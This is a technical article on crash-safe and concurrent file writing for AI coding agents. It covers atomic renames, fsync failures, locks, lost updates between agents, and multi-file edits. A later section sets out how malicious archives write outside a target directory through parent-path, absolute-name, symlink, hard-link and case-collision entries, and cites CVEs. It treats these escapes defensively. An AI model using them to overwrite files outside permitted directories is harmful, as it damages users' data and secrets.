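When a program writes to a file, the kernel usually keeps the data in memory and saves it to disk later. If only the program crashes, the kernel still has the data, but a power cut or kernel crash will lose whatever has not reached the disk.

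| Last step completed | After a program crash | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the temporary file | Old settings, plus an empty temporary file | Old settings, perhaps with a temporary file |
| 2. Write the text | Old settings, plus a full temporary file | Old settings, perhaps with an incomplete temporary file |
| 3. Flush the file | Old settings, plus a full temporary file | Old settings, usually with a full temporary file |
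| 4. Rename | New settings | Old or new settings, complete either way |
| 5. Flush the directory | New settings | New settings |

After step 4 the replacement is atomic, but it becomes durable only after step 5. The Go library *atomicfile* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) reports the two separately. If it returns no error, the new text is in place, and its `Durable` field is true only if both flushes succeeded. File tools for agents would benefit from doing the same, because if a tool reports a failed directory flush as a failed write, the model may repeat an edit that has already taken effect.

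Without step 3, a power cut after step 4 may leave `settings.json` empty, with both the old and new text lost, because the new name can reach the disk before the new text does.

For source code, step 3 is therefore worth the wait. Step 5 matters less, because the worst outcome of skipping it is having to redo the last edit. It matters more when the file records something the agent has done elsewhere. For example, an agent that sends a payment and then loses the record of it may pay twice.

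### Crash tests in 2014

The danger of renaming without flushing became widely known through ext4, a common Linux file system. Ext4 introduced delayed allocation, which waits before choosing where on the disk to put new data. This broke several applications and caused widespread data loss. According to slides from a 2014 CMU SDI Seminar, file-system developers said the applications didn't follow the Unix standard, and application developers replied that the file system was broken. The file-system developers then restored the old behaviour in certain cases.

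In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014) studied how far applications depended on such behaviour. Their first tool recorded the blocks that a file system sent to the disk, then built disk images in which some blocks were missing or reordered, as they might be after a crash. They tested six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. Renames seemed atomic on all those that used journaling or copy-on-write, the usual techniques for surviving a crash. The order in which data and names reached the disk varied widely, even between settings of the same file system. Many of the file systems detected when a program wrote a file and then renamed it, and saved the data before the rename. The tool could find cases where a guarantee failed, but couldn't prove that it always held.

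Their second tool recorded an application's system calls, worked out what a crash could leave on the disk, and checked whether the application could recover. It found 60 vulnerabilities in 11 applications, including Git, SQLite and PostgreSQL. Twelve of them led to data loss, and 25 could leave an application unable to open its data.

That total assumes a file system with very weak guarantees. On the file systems of the time, fewer of the vulnerabilities would have shown up:

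| File system and mode | All 11 applications | Git alone |
|---|---|---|
| ext3, data journaling | 10 | 2 |
| ext3, ordered | 12 | 2 |
| ext3, writeback | 16 | 2 |
| ext4, ordered | 17 | 2 |
| Btrfs | 31 | 5 |

The applications have changed since 2014, so the counts are out of date. The differences between rows are more useful, because they show that a program can pass every test on its developer's machine and still lose data on a user's machine.

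The special treatment of renames would have fixed only three of the 60, since most of the others involved different sequences of calls. Six of the 11 applications didn't flush a directory when they needed to. When Pillai and colleagues reported some of their findings, developers often dismissed problems that current file systems were not expected to expose. The developers of two Java programs also complained that Java made it hard to flush a directory.

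### When the flush fails

A flush can fail, for example because of a bad spot on the disk. Retrying is the obvious response, and the PostgreSQL database did that for 20 years.

*Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) shows why retrying a failed `fsync` doesn't work. The researchers made individual disk writes fail under ext4, XFS and Btrfs on Linux 5.2.11. After a failed flush, all three file systems marked the data in memory as saved. A second `fsync` then had nothing to write and reported success.

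On ext4 and XFS, programs could keep reading the new text from memory until the kernel dropped it, and then they saw the old contents from disk. Btrfs went back to the old contents immediately. In an ext4 mode that also journals file data, the first flush succeeded and the error appeared only at the next one, so a tool that flushes once would miss it.

The same study tested five data-management programs, and none of them handled a failed flush well enough to rule out lost or corrupted data. Redis did not even check the result of the call. A poster on the OpenLDAP mailing list disputes the result for LMDB, one of the five, arguing that the simulated failure could not occur with LMDB's single-page writes. The objection concerns the simulator used to test applications, so it doesn't affect the file-system results, which came from real kernels.

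Atomic replacement makes a failed flush fairly easy to handle because the target is still intact and the tool still has the new text in memory. The tool should delete the temporary file and report the error. To retry, it should start from step 1 with a new file instead of repeating the flush. A database that changes its files in place can't recover this way. PostgreSQL now deliberately crashes after a failed flush and rebuilds its state from a log, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* says that MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes.

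### What a tool can rely on now

In the May 2025 edition of the Linux manual, the guarantee for `rename` covers what other running processes find at the target. What remains after a power cut still depends on the file system and its settings. Newer kernels may also handle failed flushes differently from Linux 5.2.11, which dates from 2019.

Some developers no longer rely on the file system to write changes to disk in the right order. The Go package *fsatomic* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) replaced code that only renamed files, because that code left a period in which the new data existed only in memory. The package flushes both the file and the directory.

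A flush may also never return. If the disks under an OpenZFS file system fail, `fsync` waits for seconds, hours or forever. Despair Labs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail, and what happens when it does* (2024) describes changes that let it return an error instead. An agent should run its flushes where a stuck one will not block its other work, and if one does get stuck, tell the user that the save has not finished.

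### Symbolic links at the target

A rename replaces a symbolic link at the target instead of following it, so a link swapped in just before step 4 cannot redirect the write. Refusing to reuse an existing name in step 1 gives the temporary file the same protection, but the parent directories still need handle-relative lookup.

However, a rename also destroys links that users made on purpose. Many people keep their settings files in one repository and link to them from elsewhere. An atomic replacement turns the link into an ordinary file, so edits made there no longer change the copy in the repository.

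By default, pkg.go.dev's atomicfile will not write to a link. A tool can support links by resolving the link, applying the containment rule to the resulting path, and then replacing the file at that path.

The Rust library *atomwrite 0.1.13*, documented on Docs.rs, normally replaces a file by renaming a new one over it, but overwrites the file in place if it is a symbolic link or has hard links. This default is convenient for a user's own files, but in an untrusted repository it lets whoever planted the link turn off the protection that renaming provides. An agent should therefore override the default and always rename.

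### The Filesystem server's write routine

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server has used this technique since its July 2025 repairs. Glama's *Write File* reproduces the code, which in outline does the following:

```
try:
    create path, failing if the name exists, and write the text into it
on "already exists":
    temp = path + "." + 16 random bytes + ".tmp"
    try:
        write the text to temp
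        rename temp over path
    on any error:
        delete temp, and report the error
```

When an existing file is replaced, readers see either the old version or the new one. The code doesn't create the temporary file in the mode that refuses an existing name, but the name includes 16 random bytes that nobody could guess in advance.

New files get less protection because the server writes them directly under their final names. Another program can read one before it is complete, and if the disk fills up during the write, the partial file remains. Both problems would be fixed by writing each new file under a temporary name first, then giving it its final name in a step that fails if a file with that name already exists.

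The routine never flushes data to disk, so the server returns a success message to the model when the text may exist only in memory. A power cut soon afterwards can leave an empty file, depending on the file system. Flushing the temporary file before the rename would take one more call. The routine also looks up the parent directory by path at every step, so it is still vulnerable to the parent-directory race.

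The new file also gets default permissions instead of those of the file it replaces. If an agent edits a shell script this way, the script usually stops being executable. A settings file that only its owner could read may become readable by every user of the machine.

### Side effects of replacing a file

The most common side effect of atomic replacement is losing the old file's permissions, because the target name now refers to a different file. A tool should create the temporary file with private permissions, copy the old file's permissions to it through the handle, and only then flush and rename it. Copying the owner usually requires superuser privileges. Without them, a file that belonged to someone else ends up belonging to the user running the agent.

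Replacing a file also breaks its hard links. This is useful when the other name is outside the root, but it can surprise a user who relied on both names referring to the same file.

Containers can have a similar problem when a single file is mounted into them, because the mount stays attached to the old file and the program in the container keeps reading it after the replacement. This was one reason for the modified Filesystem server described in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*. The server overwrites existing files in place, which keeps their permissions and hard links, but according to its documentation an interrupted write can leave partial content. Overwriting in place makes sense for a single mounted file, but if an agent often edits files in a directory, mounting the whole directory avoids the problem and keeps atomic replacement.

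Renaming a file fails if the destination is on another disk, or even on a different mount of the same file system. A tool can instead copy the file to a temporary name on the destination disk, flush the copy, rename it there and delete the original last. A crash may then leave two copies, but it won't lose the file.

Replacing a file is harder on Windows, where a rename fails if another program has the target open in a way that forbids replacing it, as editors and virus scanners sometimes do. Developers also disagree about whether Windows can replace an existing file atomically. The safewrite library supports Windows, using a single call to Python's `os.replace()`. The atomicfile library does not, because its author does not consider Go's rename atomic there. Another Go package called fsatomic first moves the old file to a backup name and restores it if the replacement fails. A crash between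 the two moves can leave no file at the target, so programs that read the file need to check for the backup.

Finally, a program can delete its temporary files after an error or an ordinary interruption, but a power cut or a forced kill can leave them behind. According to the documentation of another MCP server on Glama, the leftover file sits beside the target, which should be intact. Leftovers may contain secrets, and in a Git repository someone may commit them by accident. The atomicfile library has a clean-up function that deletes only files that match its exact naming pattern and are older than a given age. The age limit stops it from deleting a file that another process is still writing.

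### Creating and moving without overwriting

Sometimes the tool should not replace an existing file. A model may try to create a file without having checked whether the name is taken, or move one to a guessed path. If the tool checks that the name is free and then renames the file, another process can create a file with that name between the two steps.

On Linux, the `RENAME_NOREPLACE` flag of `renameat2` makes a rename fail if the target exists. The file system has to support the flag. According to the Linux man-pages, ext4 has supported it since Linux 3.15, Btrfs since 3.17 and XFS since 4.0. macOS has a similar call, `renameatx_np`, and Windows lets a program rename with replacement turned off. A tool can therefore write a complete temporary file and give it its final name only if that name is free.

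Where the flag isn't available, the tool can use a hard link instead. Creating a hard link fails if the name already exists, so the tool links the finished file to its final name and then removes the temporary name. A crash between the two calls leaves two names for one complete file.

OpenClaw's fs-safe library uses this fallback on Linux when the native helper is installed but the file system rejects the flag. It uses an ordinary rename for directories because they can't have hard links. According to OpenClaw, the rename could replace an empty directory that another program creates at the same moment, but not one with files in it. Neither fallback guarantees durability.

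Unlike `move()`, the library's `write()` replaces an existing file by default. This difference is sensible because a mistaken write destroys only the existing file's contents, while a mistaken move also removes the source file from its original location.

In two cases, the result that `rename` reports can mislead a model about whether a file moved. If the source and destination are hard links to the same file, the call reports success but does nothing, so both names remain. On NFS, a network file system, the call can report failure after the server has renamed the file. A tool should therefore check both names before telling the model what happened.

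Linux can also exchange two names in one step, using the `RENAME_EXCHANGE` flag. After the exchange, the old version has the temporary name, and the tool can keep it as a backup.

### write-file-atomic and replaceFileAtomic

JavaScript developers often use a library for all this. The defaults of write-file-atomic and fs-safe's `replaceFileAtomic` differ in ways that matter to an agent:

| | write-file-atomic | `replaceFileAtomic` |
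|---|---|---|
| Flush the temporary file | Yes, unless turned off | Only with `syncTempFile` |
| Flush the directory | No | Only with `syncParentDir` |
| Keep the old permissions | Yes, unless the caller sets others | Only if the caller asks |
| If the rename fails | Reports the error | Can retry, then copy, if the caller asks |

The default flush and permission settings in Chromium's copy of the *write-file-atomic* library suit most settings files. The library also tries to keep the original file's owner, and it queues writes to the same file within one process. The queue does not prevent lost updates, which can occur even when every write is atomic.

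Its source code, in a copy hosted by Internet2, is less suitable for paths that come from a model. It resolves the target's symbolic links before it writes, so it replaces whatever file a link leads to, even outside the root. It also opens the temporary file in a mode that accepts an existing name. That name is a hash of the process number and a few other nonrandom values, so another local process might predict it and plant a link there. The code also calls `write` only once and ignores how many bytes the system accepted, so it could rename an incomplete file into place on a nearly full disk.

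`replaceFileAtomic` leaves almost every choice to the caller. OpenClaw's example turns on both flushes and sets the file's permissions explicitly, which is a good starting point. The copy fallback is for Windows-style permission errors, but copying over the target can expose a half-written file again. For important files, it is safer to retry the rename a few times and report an error if it still fails.

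The function takes an ordinary file path and does not check it against a root, so it is best for the agent's own state files. For paths from a model, fs-safe's `root()` object has a `write()` method that combines the boundary checks with atomic replacement.

In Go, `os.Root`'s own `WriteFile` is not atomic, but atomicfile's `WriteFileInRoot` combines `os.Root` with all five steps. It supports only Linux, and its author doesn't guarantee that it is fit for production use. When atomicfile's `WriteFile` creates missing parent directories, it flushes only the one that directly contains the file. A power cut could therefore lose a new directory and the file inside it, unless the caller creates and flushes the directories first.

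## Two writers at once, and changes that span several files

Atomic replacement guarantees that a saved file is complete, but the new version can still leave out a change that another writer has just made. Suppose two agents share `settings.json`. Version 1 sets the theme to light and turns automatic tests off. The user asks agent A for a dark theme and asks agent B to turn the tests on.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Contents of `settings.json` |
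|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Reads version 1 | | Light, tests off |
| T2 | | Reads version 1 | Light, tests off |
| T3 | Saves its version | | Dark, tests off |
| T4 | | Saves its version | Light, tests on |

Both saves were atomic, and no reader saw a damaged file. But agent B started from version 1, so its save set the theme back to light. This is called a lost update. Neither agent got an error, and agent A had already told the user that the theme was dark.

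Warlock.js' *Safely overwrite a JSON config* warns that its `atomic` option doesn't prevent this, because the library deliberately has no file locking.

GitHub's Copilot CLI had the same flaw in version 0.0.402. lindz0 explains in *Config file race condition when running multiple CLI sessions simultaneously* that each session read `config.json` at startup, kept it in memory and wrote the whole file back after any change. If one session added a trusted folder and another then added an allowed web address, the second save erased the folder. The gap between reading and writing could last as long as the session. It would be worse for security if the user removed a trusted folder in one session, because the next save from another could put it back.

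### Holding a lock

One remedy is to let only one program at a time read, change and save the file:

1. Take a lock, waiting if another program has it.
2. Read the file again, even if an earlier version is in memory.
3. Change only the field in question.
4. Replace the file atomically.
5. Release the lock.

In the example, agent B would read the dark theme in step 2 and keep it. OpenClaw's fs-safe library has a `jsonStore` object that works this way. The caller passes a function that turns the current settings into the new ones, and the library runs it on the file's contents at that moment. The lock is off unless a developer turns it on.

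Programs should lock a separate file that none of them replaces. Suppose they lock `settings.json` itself, and agent B is waiting while agent A saves. Agent A's rename puts a new file at that name, but agent B is still waiting for the lock on the old file. Once agent B gets that lock, a third program can hold a lock on the new file at the same time.

Operating systems provide locks that the kernel releases when a process exits, even if it crashes. The documentation for filelock, a Python library, recommends these for nearly all uses. Network file systems may not support them. Some programs use a lock file instead. A program takes the lock by creating the file in a mode that fails if the file already exists, and releases the lock by deleting the file.

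If the program crashes in between, the lock file remains and blocks everyone. Programs therefore usually write their process number into it, so that a waiting program can check whether the owner is still running and delete the file if not. This recovery step is easy to get wrong. *refactor(usage-log): delegate cross-process lock to plugin-sdk/file-lock*, a change in a personal copy of OpenClaw's code, describes two bugs in one such lock:

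- A program could crash after creating the lock file but before writing its number. The other programs treated the empty file as a valid lock and waited until someone deleted it by hand.
- Two waiting programs could both decide that a lock was stale. The faster one deleted it and took a new lock, and then the slower one deleted that new lock. Both went on to change the file.

The change replaced this code with a shared version that checks that the lock file is still the same one just before deleting it. A much smaller gap remains because the deletion still looks up the file by name.

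A process number only identifies a process on its own machine, and a process can be alive but stuck. In one of filelock's lock types, the owner updates the lock file's timestamp every 30 seconds by default, so that others can treat a lock with no recent update as stale. But a laptop may go to sleep while its agent holds the lock. Another program then takes the lock, and when the laptop wakes, the agent carries on as if it still held it.

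Locks also work only if every writer uses them, and a user's text editor won't.

### Checking the version

A lock causes little delay if the program holds it for only a few milliseconds. But an agent may read a file, spend several minutes on model calls and only then write. If it held the lock all that time, every other agent would have to wait.

A version check lets all the writers continue. When an agent reads the file, the tool records a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Before saving an edit, the tool reads the file again and refuses if the hash is different. After a refusal, the agent has to read the new version and redo the edit, which takes more model calls. If the file changes often, this can happen several times in a row.

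Timestamps are faster to check than hashes but less reliable. A cloud backup or virus scanner can update a file's timestamp without changing the text, which causes a false refusal. Moving an older file into place can give the file new text but an earlier timestamp. Two quick writes may get the same timestamp on a file system that records time coarsely.

Neither check is enough by itself, because another agent can save between the check and the rename:

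1. Agent B's tool confirms that the file is still version 1.
2. Agent A renames version 2 into place.
3. Agent B renames its own version over it, and agent A's change is lost.

An ordinary rename can't check that a file still has certain contents before replacing it. The tool therefore needs to hold a short lock while it checks the file's version and renames. The version check detects changes made in the minutes between the agent's read and the lock. Linux's `RENAME_EXCHANGE` can help when another program ignores locks. The tool swaps the new file with the existing one, then checks the hash of the file it displaced. If that isn't the version the agent read, the displaced file still contains the other program's change, which can be merged.

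A check on the target file alone can also miss a conflict. An agent may edit `server.py` based on a function it read in `config.py`, which another agent then changes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) presents STORM, a system that allows a write only if everything the agent has read is still current. This catches more conflicts, but an agent that has read fifty files will have more writes refused, many because of changes that don't affect its edit.

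Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured the effect of these delays on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data. Standard locking and version checks lost nearly all the speed gained from running agents in parallel. Their own system notifies agents of conflicting writes, and each model judges whether its plan still works and repairs only the steps that depended on the old data. It ran 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. This approach may suit source code, which tests can check afterwards, but a short lock is better for a list of permissions because it is simple and a mistake there can do serious harm.

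### Giving the file one owner

The third remedy is to let a single process do all the writing. Other programs send it requests such as "turn the tests on", and it carries them out one at a time, so there is no lock file to go stale.

The same copy of OpenClaw contains *fix: replace file-based session store lock with in-process Promise chain mutex*. With this change, updates to the file that records sessions wait in a queue inside one process instead of using a file-based lock. Its test starts ten updates at once, with random delays, to check that none is lost.

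The queue doesn't protect the file if a second copy of the program starts and writes to it. If the process that owns the queue crashes or hangs, no writer can save anything.

People can assign each source file to one writer. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's agent teams, in which several sessions work together, to give each teammate a different set of files because two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites. The teammates pick tasks from a shared list, which uses file locking to prevent two of them from claiming the same task. Dividing the files reduces conflicts, but most projects have a few files that everyone needs to change, such as the list of dependencies.

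### How coding agents handle stale files

Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one piece of text with another. According to Anthropic, the old text has to match the file exactly, down to the spaces, and appear only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. The model normally has to read the file first, although newer models can skip this step if reading the file wouldn't need the user's permission.

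Exact matching works as a version check on the lines being changed. If agent A changes the theme and agent B then edits the line about tests, agent B's old text still matches and both changes survive. If both edit the same line, the second edit fails and the model has to read the file again.

Claude Code used to be stricter about changes elsewhere in a file. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside account from April 2026, describes a check that began with timestamps. If the file looked newer, the tool refused the edit unless the model had read the whole file and the contents were unchanged. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code allows an edit to a changed file if the old text still matches exactly and unambiguously and Claude Code can read the file without prompting. The result includes a notice to the model that the file has other changes.

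The newer rule avoids many pointless refusals, but it can let through an edit that no longer makes sense, such as when another agent has changed the meaning of a variable earlier in the file. The notice comes after the edit, so the model has to act on it. A tool that replaces whole files still needs the version check because it has no old text to match.

OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a tool that sends changes as diffs, which list the lines to remove and add. The developer writes the code that applies them. OpenAI's sample reads the current file, applies the diff and writes the result, without checking whether the file has changed since it was read. Other code in the same process can't run between those calls, but another process can save the file between the read and the write. The sample also overwrites the file in place instead of replacing it atomically.

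### Separate working copies

Agents can avoid overwriting each other's work by using separate copies. Git supports this with worktrees, which are extra working directories with their own files and branch but a shared history. Claude Code can start a session or a helper agent in its own worktree. Each worktree needs its own project setup, and someone has to merge the branches at the end. Git reports a conflict if two branches changed the same lines, but changes in different places can merge cleanly and still break the program.

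Claude Code blocks its file tools from editing the main copy during a worktree session. It also checks the text of shell commands for Git operations on the main copy, but Anthropic says it doesn't track which files a command writes, so `cp` can still change files in the main copy. If the user permanently approves a command in one worktree, Claude Code saves the approval in the main copy's settings file and applies it in every worktree.

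*claude code ate my repo* describes ten sessions running in one repository without separate worktrees. They all used the same Git index, the file that lists what goes into the next commit. The index went missing or became corrupted, and a session that was adding one file created a new index containing only that file. A commit from such an index records every other file as deleted. The author blames a race between sessions, which fits the evidence but is partly a guess. Each worktree has its own index, so sessions in separate worktrees couldn't have collided this way.

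Agents can also edit one shared project while software continuously merges their changes. *AgentRoom* (2026) does this with a CRDT, a data structure designed so that copies that have received the same edits end up with the same text, whatever order the edits arrived in. That text may still be wrong. For example, if two agents each add the same missing import, the merged file can contain it twice.

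### Claude Code's configuration file

Agents have damaged their own files this way too. Claude Code keeps its global state, including login details, in `~/.claude.json`, and running several sessions at once could corrupt that file. In a proposal titled *RFC*, outside contributor 4RH1T3CT0R7 linked the problem to more than 30 open reports and dated the first to June 2025.

4RH1T3CT0R7 decompiled version 2.1.59 and found that it already had both a lock and atomic replacement, but abandoned them when something went wrong:

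- If the rename failed on Windows, the program overwrote the file in place.
- If it couldn't get the lock, it saved without one.
- If it read a half-written file, it reported corruption instead of trying again.

Renames and locks are most likely to fail when several sessions are writing, so the file lost its protection when it was most at risk. The program called its save function from 74 places, which made collisions more likely.

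The proposal was to retry the rename and the lock instead of going on without them, retry failed reads, combine frequent saves, and move fast-changing data to a separate file. The pull request was closed without being merged. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists two fixes on 26 February. Version 2.1.59 fixed corruption that could wipe the user's login when several sessions ran together, and version 2.1.61 fixed concurrent writes corrupting the file on Windows. The second fix matches the Windows fallback that 4RH1T3CT0R7 found, although the entry doesn't give a cause.

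Nine days later, version 2.1.71 stopped several sessions from losing each other's plugin installations. It also gave forked conversations separate plan files, because edits in one fork had been overwriting the other's.

Kilo Code, another coding agent, had a similar problem in version 0.17.0. ActaVerba reports in *Kilocode CLI Race Condition* that parallel sessions left extra closing braces in `config.json`, which made it invalid. Extra text remains at the end of a file when a shorter version partly overwrites a longer one, and atomic replacement would prevent that.

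### A crash between the second and third edits

An atomic rename replaces only one file, so it can't update three files together. Suppose an agent changes a function's name from `load` to `load_config`. It has to edit `config.py`, which defines the function, and `server.py` and `worker.py`, which call it. If the computer loses power after the agent has replaced the first two files, `worker.py` still calls `load`, which `config.py` no longer defines.

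All three files are complete, but `worker.py` still calls `load`, which no longer exists. The server starts normally and the worker fails. What happens next depends on what the agent did beforehand:

| Preparation | State after the crash | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two new files, one old | Someone has to work out which edit is missing |
| Staged copy of the directory | Original untouched, copy partly edited | Delete the copy or finish it |
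| Log of intended steps | Two new files, one old, and the log | Carry out the third replacement |
| Git commit before the edits | Two new files, one old | Restore both changed files from the commit |

With a staged copy, the agent makes all its edits in a second directory and then swaps the two. An ordinary rename can't do this if the original has files in it, but `RENAME_EXCHANGE` can. fs-safe provides `replaceDirectoryAtomic` for replacing whole directories. The swap discards anything someone else changed in the original in the meantime, which is a lost update on a larger scale. If the agent swaps the root, it has to open a new handle, because the old one still refers to the old directory.

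A log avoids copying the whole project:

1. Write the three new versions to temporary files and flush them.
2. Write a log that lists each target, the hashes of its old and new contents, and the name of its temporary file. Flush the log and its directory.
3. Rename the temporary files over their targets.
4. Flush the directories, then delete the log.

After a restart, the agent first looks for a log. If the log is incomplete, no target has changed, so the agent deletes the temporary files. If it is complete, the agent compares each target with the two hashes. Here `config.py` and `server.py` match their new hashes, so they need nothing more. `worker.py` matches its old hash, so the agent renames its temporary file into place. If another crash interrupts the recovery, the agent can safely start it again.

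A file that matches neither hash has changed since the crash, and the agent should stop and ask the user. Similarly, when OpenClaw's repair tool finds a move that was interrupted after creating the new name but before removing the old one, it completes the move only if both names are hard links to the same file.

The log makes the change recoverable, but other programs can still read a mix of old and new files while the renames are in progress. A development server that reloads files may briefly run the new `config.py` with the old `worker.py`.

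*StagedWorkspace* (2026) combines staging with a log. It keeps the accepted files separate from an ordered journal of proposed operations, lets people review the differences, and commits them as one transaction. To undo a commit, it applies the reverse of each edit.

Some tools are meant to make all-or-nothing edits without a log. According to its documentation, *apply_patch* validates every change before writing anything and restores the original files if a file-system error interrupts it. Validating first is useful in any tool, because a mismatch in the third file then prevents the edits to the first two. But the rollback code can't run if a power cut stops the program. Recovery then depends on whether the originals are on disk and whether something restores them at the next start.

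For source code, a Git commit is usually the simplest way to prepare for a change that spans several files. Git stores all the new contents before pointing the branch at the new commit, so history never contains half a commit. Git updates the working files one by one, so they don't have this protection. A commit also leaves out ignored files. The agent should save the user's unfinished work before it starts, or restoring the old versions will discard that work too.

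A database suits the agent's own state better. SQLite, which stores a database in an ordinary file, can change several records in one transaction. If a transaction is left unfinished, SQLite discards it when a program next opens the file. It also handles the locking. 4RH1T3CT0R7 suggested it as a later replacement for Claude Code's configuration file. SQLite doesn't help with the project itself, because compilers and editors work on source files.

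An edit can also fail without a crash, and the tool then needs a rule for handling the other edits. OpenAI lets developers choose between undoing everything and reporting each file separately. Since version 2.1.47, Claude Code has let parallel edits finish when one of them fails. That makes sense for unrelated edits, but if the `worker.py` edit fails, the project is left in the same state as after the power cut. The model does get an error message, though, and can retry the failed edit.

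## How archive entries write outside the target directory

Unpacking an archive also changes many files at once. Agents often unpack archives when they install plugins and skills (folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks), download command-line tools, or open ZIP files that users upload.

Archives need more care than single writes because one entry can change where a later one lands.

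### What an archive stores

A TAR file is a series of entries, each with a header followed by the file's data. According to the documentation for `tarfile`, Python's standard module for these files, the header includes a name, a type, permissions, an owner and, for links, a target. Part of the header for a symbolic link might look like this:

```
name       docs/latest
type       symbolic link
link name  v2
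mode       0777
```

Other types include ordinary files, directories, hard links, devices and named pipes. A symbolic link's target is relative to the directory that contains the link, so this one leads to `docs/v2`. A hard link's target is relative to the top of the archive.

A ZIP file has similar entries and ends with a list of them. The format has no separate field for Unix permissions, so archiving programs store them in each entry's "external attributes", which can also mark the entry as a symbolic link. Only some extractors use this information. For example, Python's `ZipFile.extract` ignores the executable permission, according to *PEP 721*, a standard for unpacking Python packages.

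In both formats, an entry's name is just text. Whoever creates the archive doesn't know where it will be unpacked, so only the extractor can keep the files in one directory. TAR's other features come from its original use, backing up files to tape. *PEP 706* (Viktorin, 2023), a proposal to make Python's extraction safer, gives the example of a workstation backup, which has to restore permissions, special files and links to system configuration. A plugin archive rarely needs any of these.

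Two programs can also read the same archive differently. In October 2025, Python (2025) announced that its `zipfile` module assumed the position of an index record in large-format ZIP files instead of using the position stored in the file. A crafted archive could therefore appear to have different contents in `zipfile` than in other programs. A tool that checks the names with one library and unpacks with another may write files it never checked.

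### Five ways out of the target directory

Suppose an agent unpacks a plugin into `/work/app/plugin` with an extractor that checks nothing. Each of these archives would overwrite the same file, `/work/app_secrets/key.txt`:

| Escape | Entries | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent directory | `../../app_secrets/key.txt` | Containment rule on the joined path |
| Absolute name | `/work/app_secrets/key.txt` | Refuse absolute names |
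| Symbolic link | `docs`, a link to `/work/app_secrets`, then `docs/key.txt` | Refuse links that lead outside, and check the path on disk before each write |
| Hard link | `notes.txt`, a hard link to the key file, then an ordinary file called `notes.txt` | Containment rule on the link's target, or refuse hard links |
| Colliding names | `Docs`, a link to `/work/app_secrets`, then `docs/key.txt`, on a disk that ignores case | The same checks as for symbolic links, made on the disk itself |

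During extraction, the containment rule has to check each path against the target directory rather than the agent's root, `/work/app`. An entry called `../settings.json` stays inside the root but overwrites the agent's settings. The rule also needs the path separator after the directory name, as in the sample code in Snyk's *zip slip cheat sheet*.

Some extractors strip the leading slash from an absolute name instead of refusing it, which would put the file at `plugin/work/app_secrets/key.txt`. This is safe on Unix but doesn't handle names that start with a Windows drive letter. In April, Coopersmith (2026), in *[CVE-2026-3087] shutil.unpack_archive() doesn't check for Windows absolute paths in ZIPs*, passed on a warning from Python's developers that `shutil.unpack_archive()` extracted such entries outside the target directory.

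The symbolic-link escape is harder to catch because neither name looks suspicious. Checking every name before unpacking doesn't help, even with the canonical path, because `docs` doesn't exist yet. The extractor has to check each entry's path on disk just before writing it, or use handle-relative lookup that refuses links. Either method also catches links that were already in the target directory. The extractor should still refuse to create a link that leads outside, since another tool may follow it later, as Claude Code did in CVE-2026-39861.

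The hard-link escape uses two entries with the same name. The first makes `notes.txt` a hard link to a key outside the target directory, and the second is a regular file. TAR permits duplicate names so that a backup program can add a newer version of a file to the end of a tape. If the extractor opens the existing `notes.txt` and writes into it, the key changes. Replacing `notes.txt` instead of overwriting it prevents that change, but the agent could still read the key through `notes.txt` before the second entry is extracted, or if there is no second entry.

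Names that differ only in case are dangerous when an extractor keeps its own record of the directories it has created. node-tar, the TAR library behind the JavaScript package manager npm, kept such a record to avoid checking the disk repeatedly. According to an earlier advisory on npm, an archive could defeat this record with names that node-tar treated as different but that Unicode normalisation or Windows short names made equivalent. Checking the disk each time avoids the problem because the operating system applies its own rules for comparing names.

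### CVE-2007-4559 and Zip Slip

Python's developers heard about both the `..` and symbolic-link escapes in August 2007. Löwis (2007), in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, replied "I must admit I fail to see the bug" and asked whether the superuser should simply be more careful when unpacking files. In the same thread, Matejek (2007) answered that GNU tar, the standard Linux tool, is not supposed to place files outside its working directory unless the user asks it to. The flaw was assigned CVE-2007-4559, but `tarfile` kept working the same way.

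Lars Gustäbel, the maintainer of Python's `tarfile` module, later defended this behaviour on Python's bug tracker as "a conscious decision, not an accident". The module followed the Unix standard, and its documentation warned people not to unpack untrusted archives without inspecting them. A commenter suggested in reply that the module refuse files outside the destination, links that lead outside it, and devices. The commenter conceded that this would not make `tarfile` fully secure, but said it would make it much safer with little effort.

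Gustäbel assumed that callers could inspect an archive properly. Viktorin points out that this is difficult, because the caller may have to work out how each entry would change the disk before judging the next. Many people skipped the inspection or got it wrong.

The same flaw was common far beyond Python. On 5 June 2018 the security company Snyk named it Zip Slip in *Public Disclosure of a Critical Arbitrary File Overwrite Vulnerability* (2018). Snyk found that it affected thousands of projects, including ones from HP, Amazon, Apache and Pivotal. Despite its name, the flaw also affected TAR, RAR and 7z files, among others, according to The Hacker News' *'Zip Slip' Vulnerability Affects Thousands of Projects Across Many Ecosystems* (2018).

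Snyk's *Behind the disclosure* reports that more than half of the first libraries its team examined, in Java, JavaScript and Go, did not validate the names in archives. Java was the worst affected. According to Snyk's technical paper *Zip Slip*, Java had no central library for unpacking archives, so developers wrote and shared their own code. This sharing could spread one faulty snippet to many programs.

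The Python project's discussion was still unresolved in January 2023, when a post titled *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559* reopened it. The renewed discussion led to PEP 706, which added extraction filters in Python 3.12.

### What Python's data filter refuses

An extraction filter is a function that `tarfile` calls just before it extracts each entry. The filter can approve the entry, change its details, skip it or raise an error. Because it runs then, it can account for links that earlier entries created. Python provides three filters. `fully_trusted` makes no checks, `tar` roughly follows GNU tar, and `data` is for archives that contain only ordinary files meant for use on any system.

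The `data` filter strips leading slashes from names and then refuses:

- names that are still absolute, such as `C:/foo` on Windows
- entries that would land outside the destination after following symbolic links
- symbolic and hard links with absolute targets or targets outside the destination
- device files and named pipes

It also ignores the stored owner and removes risky permissions, such as the right for other users to write to a file.

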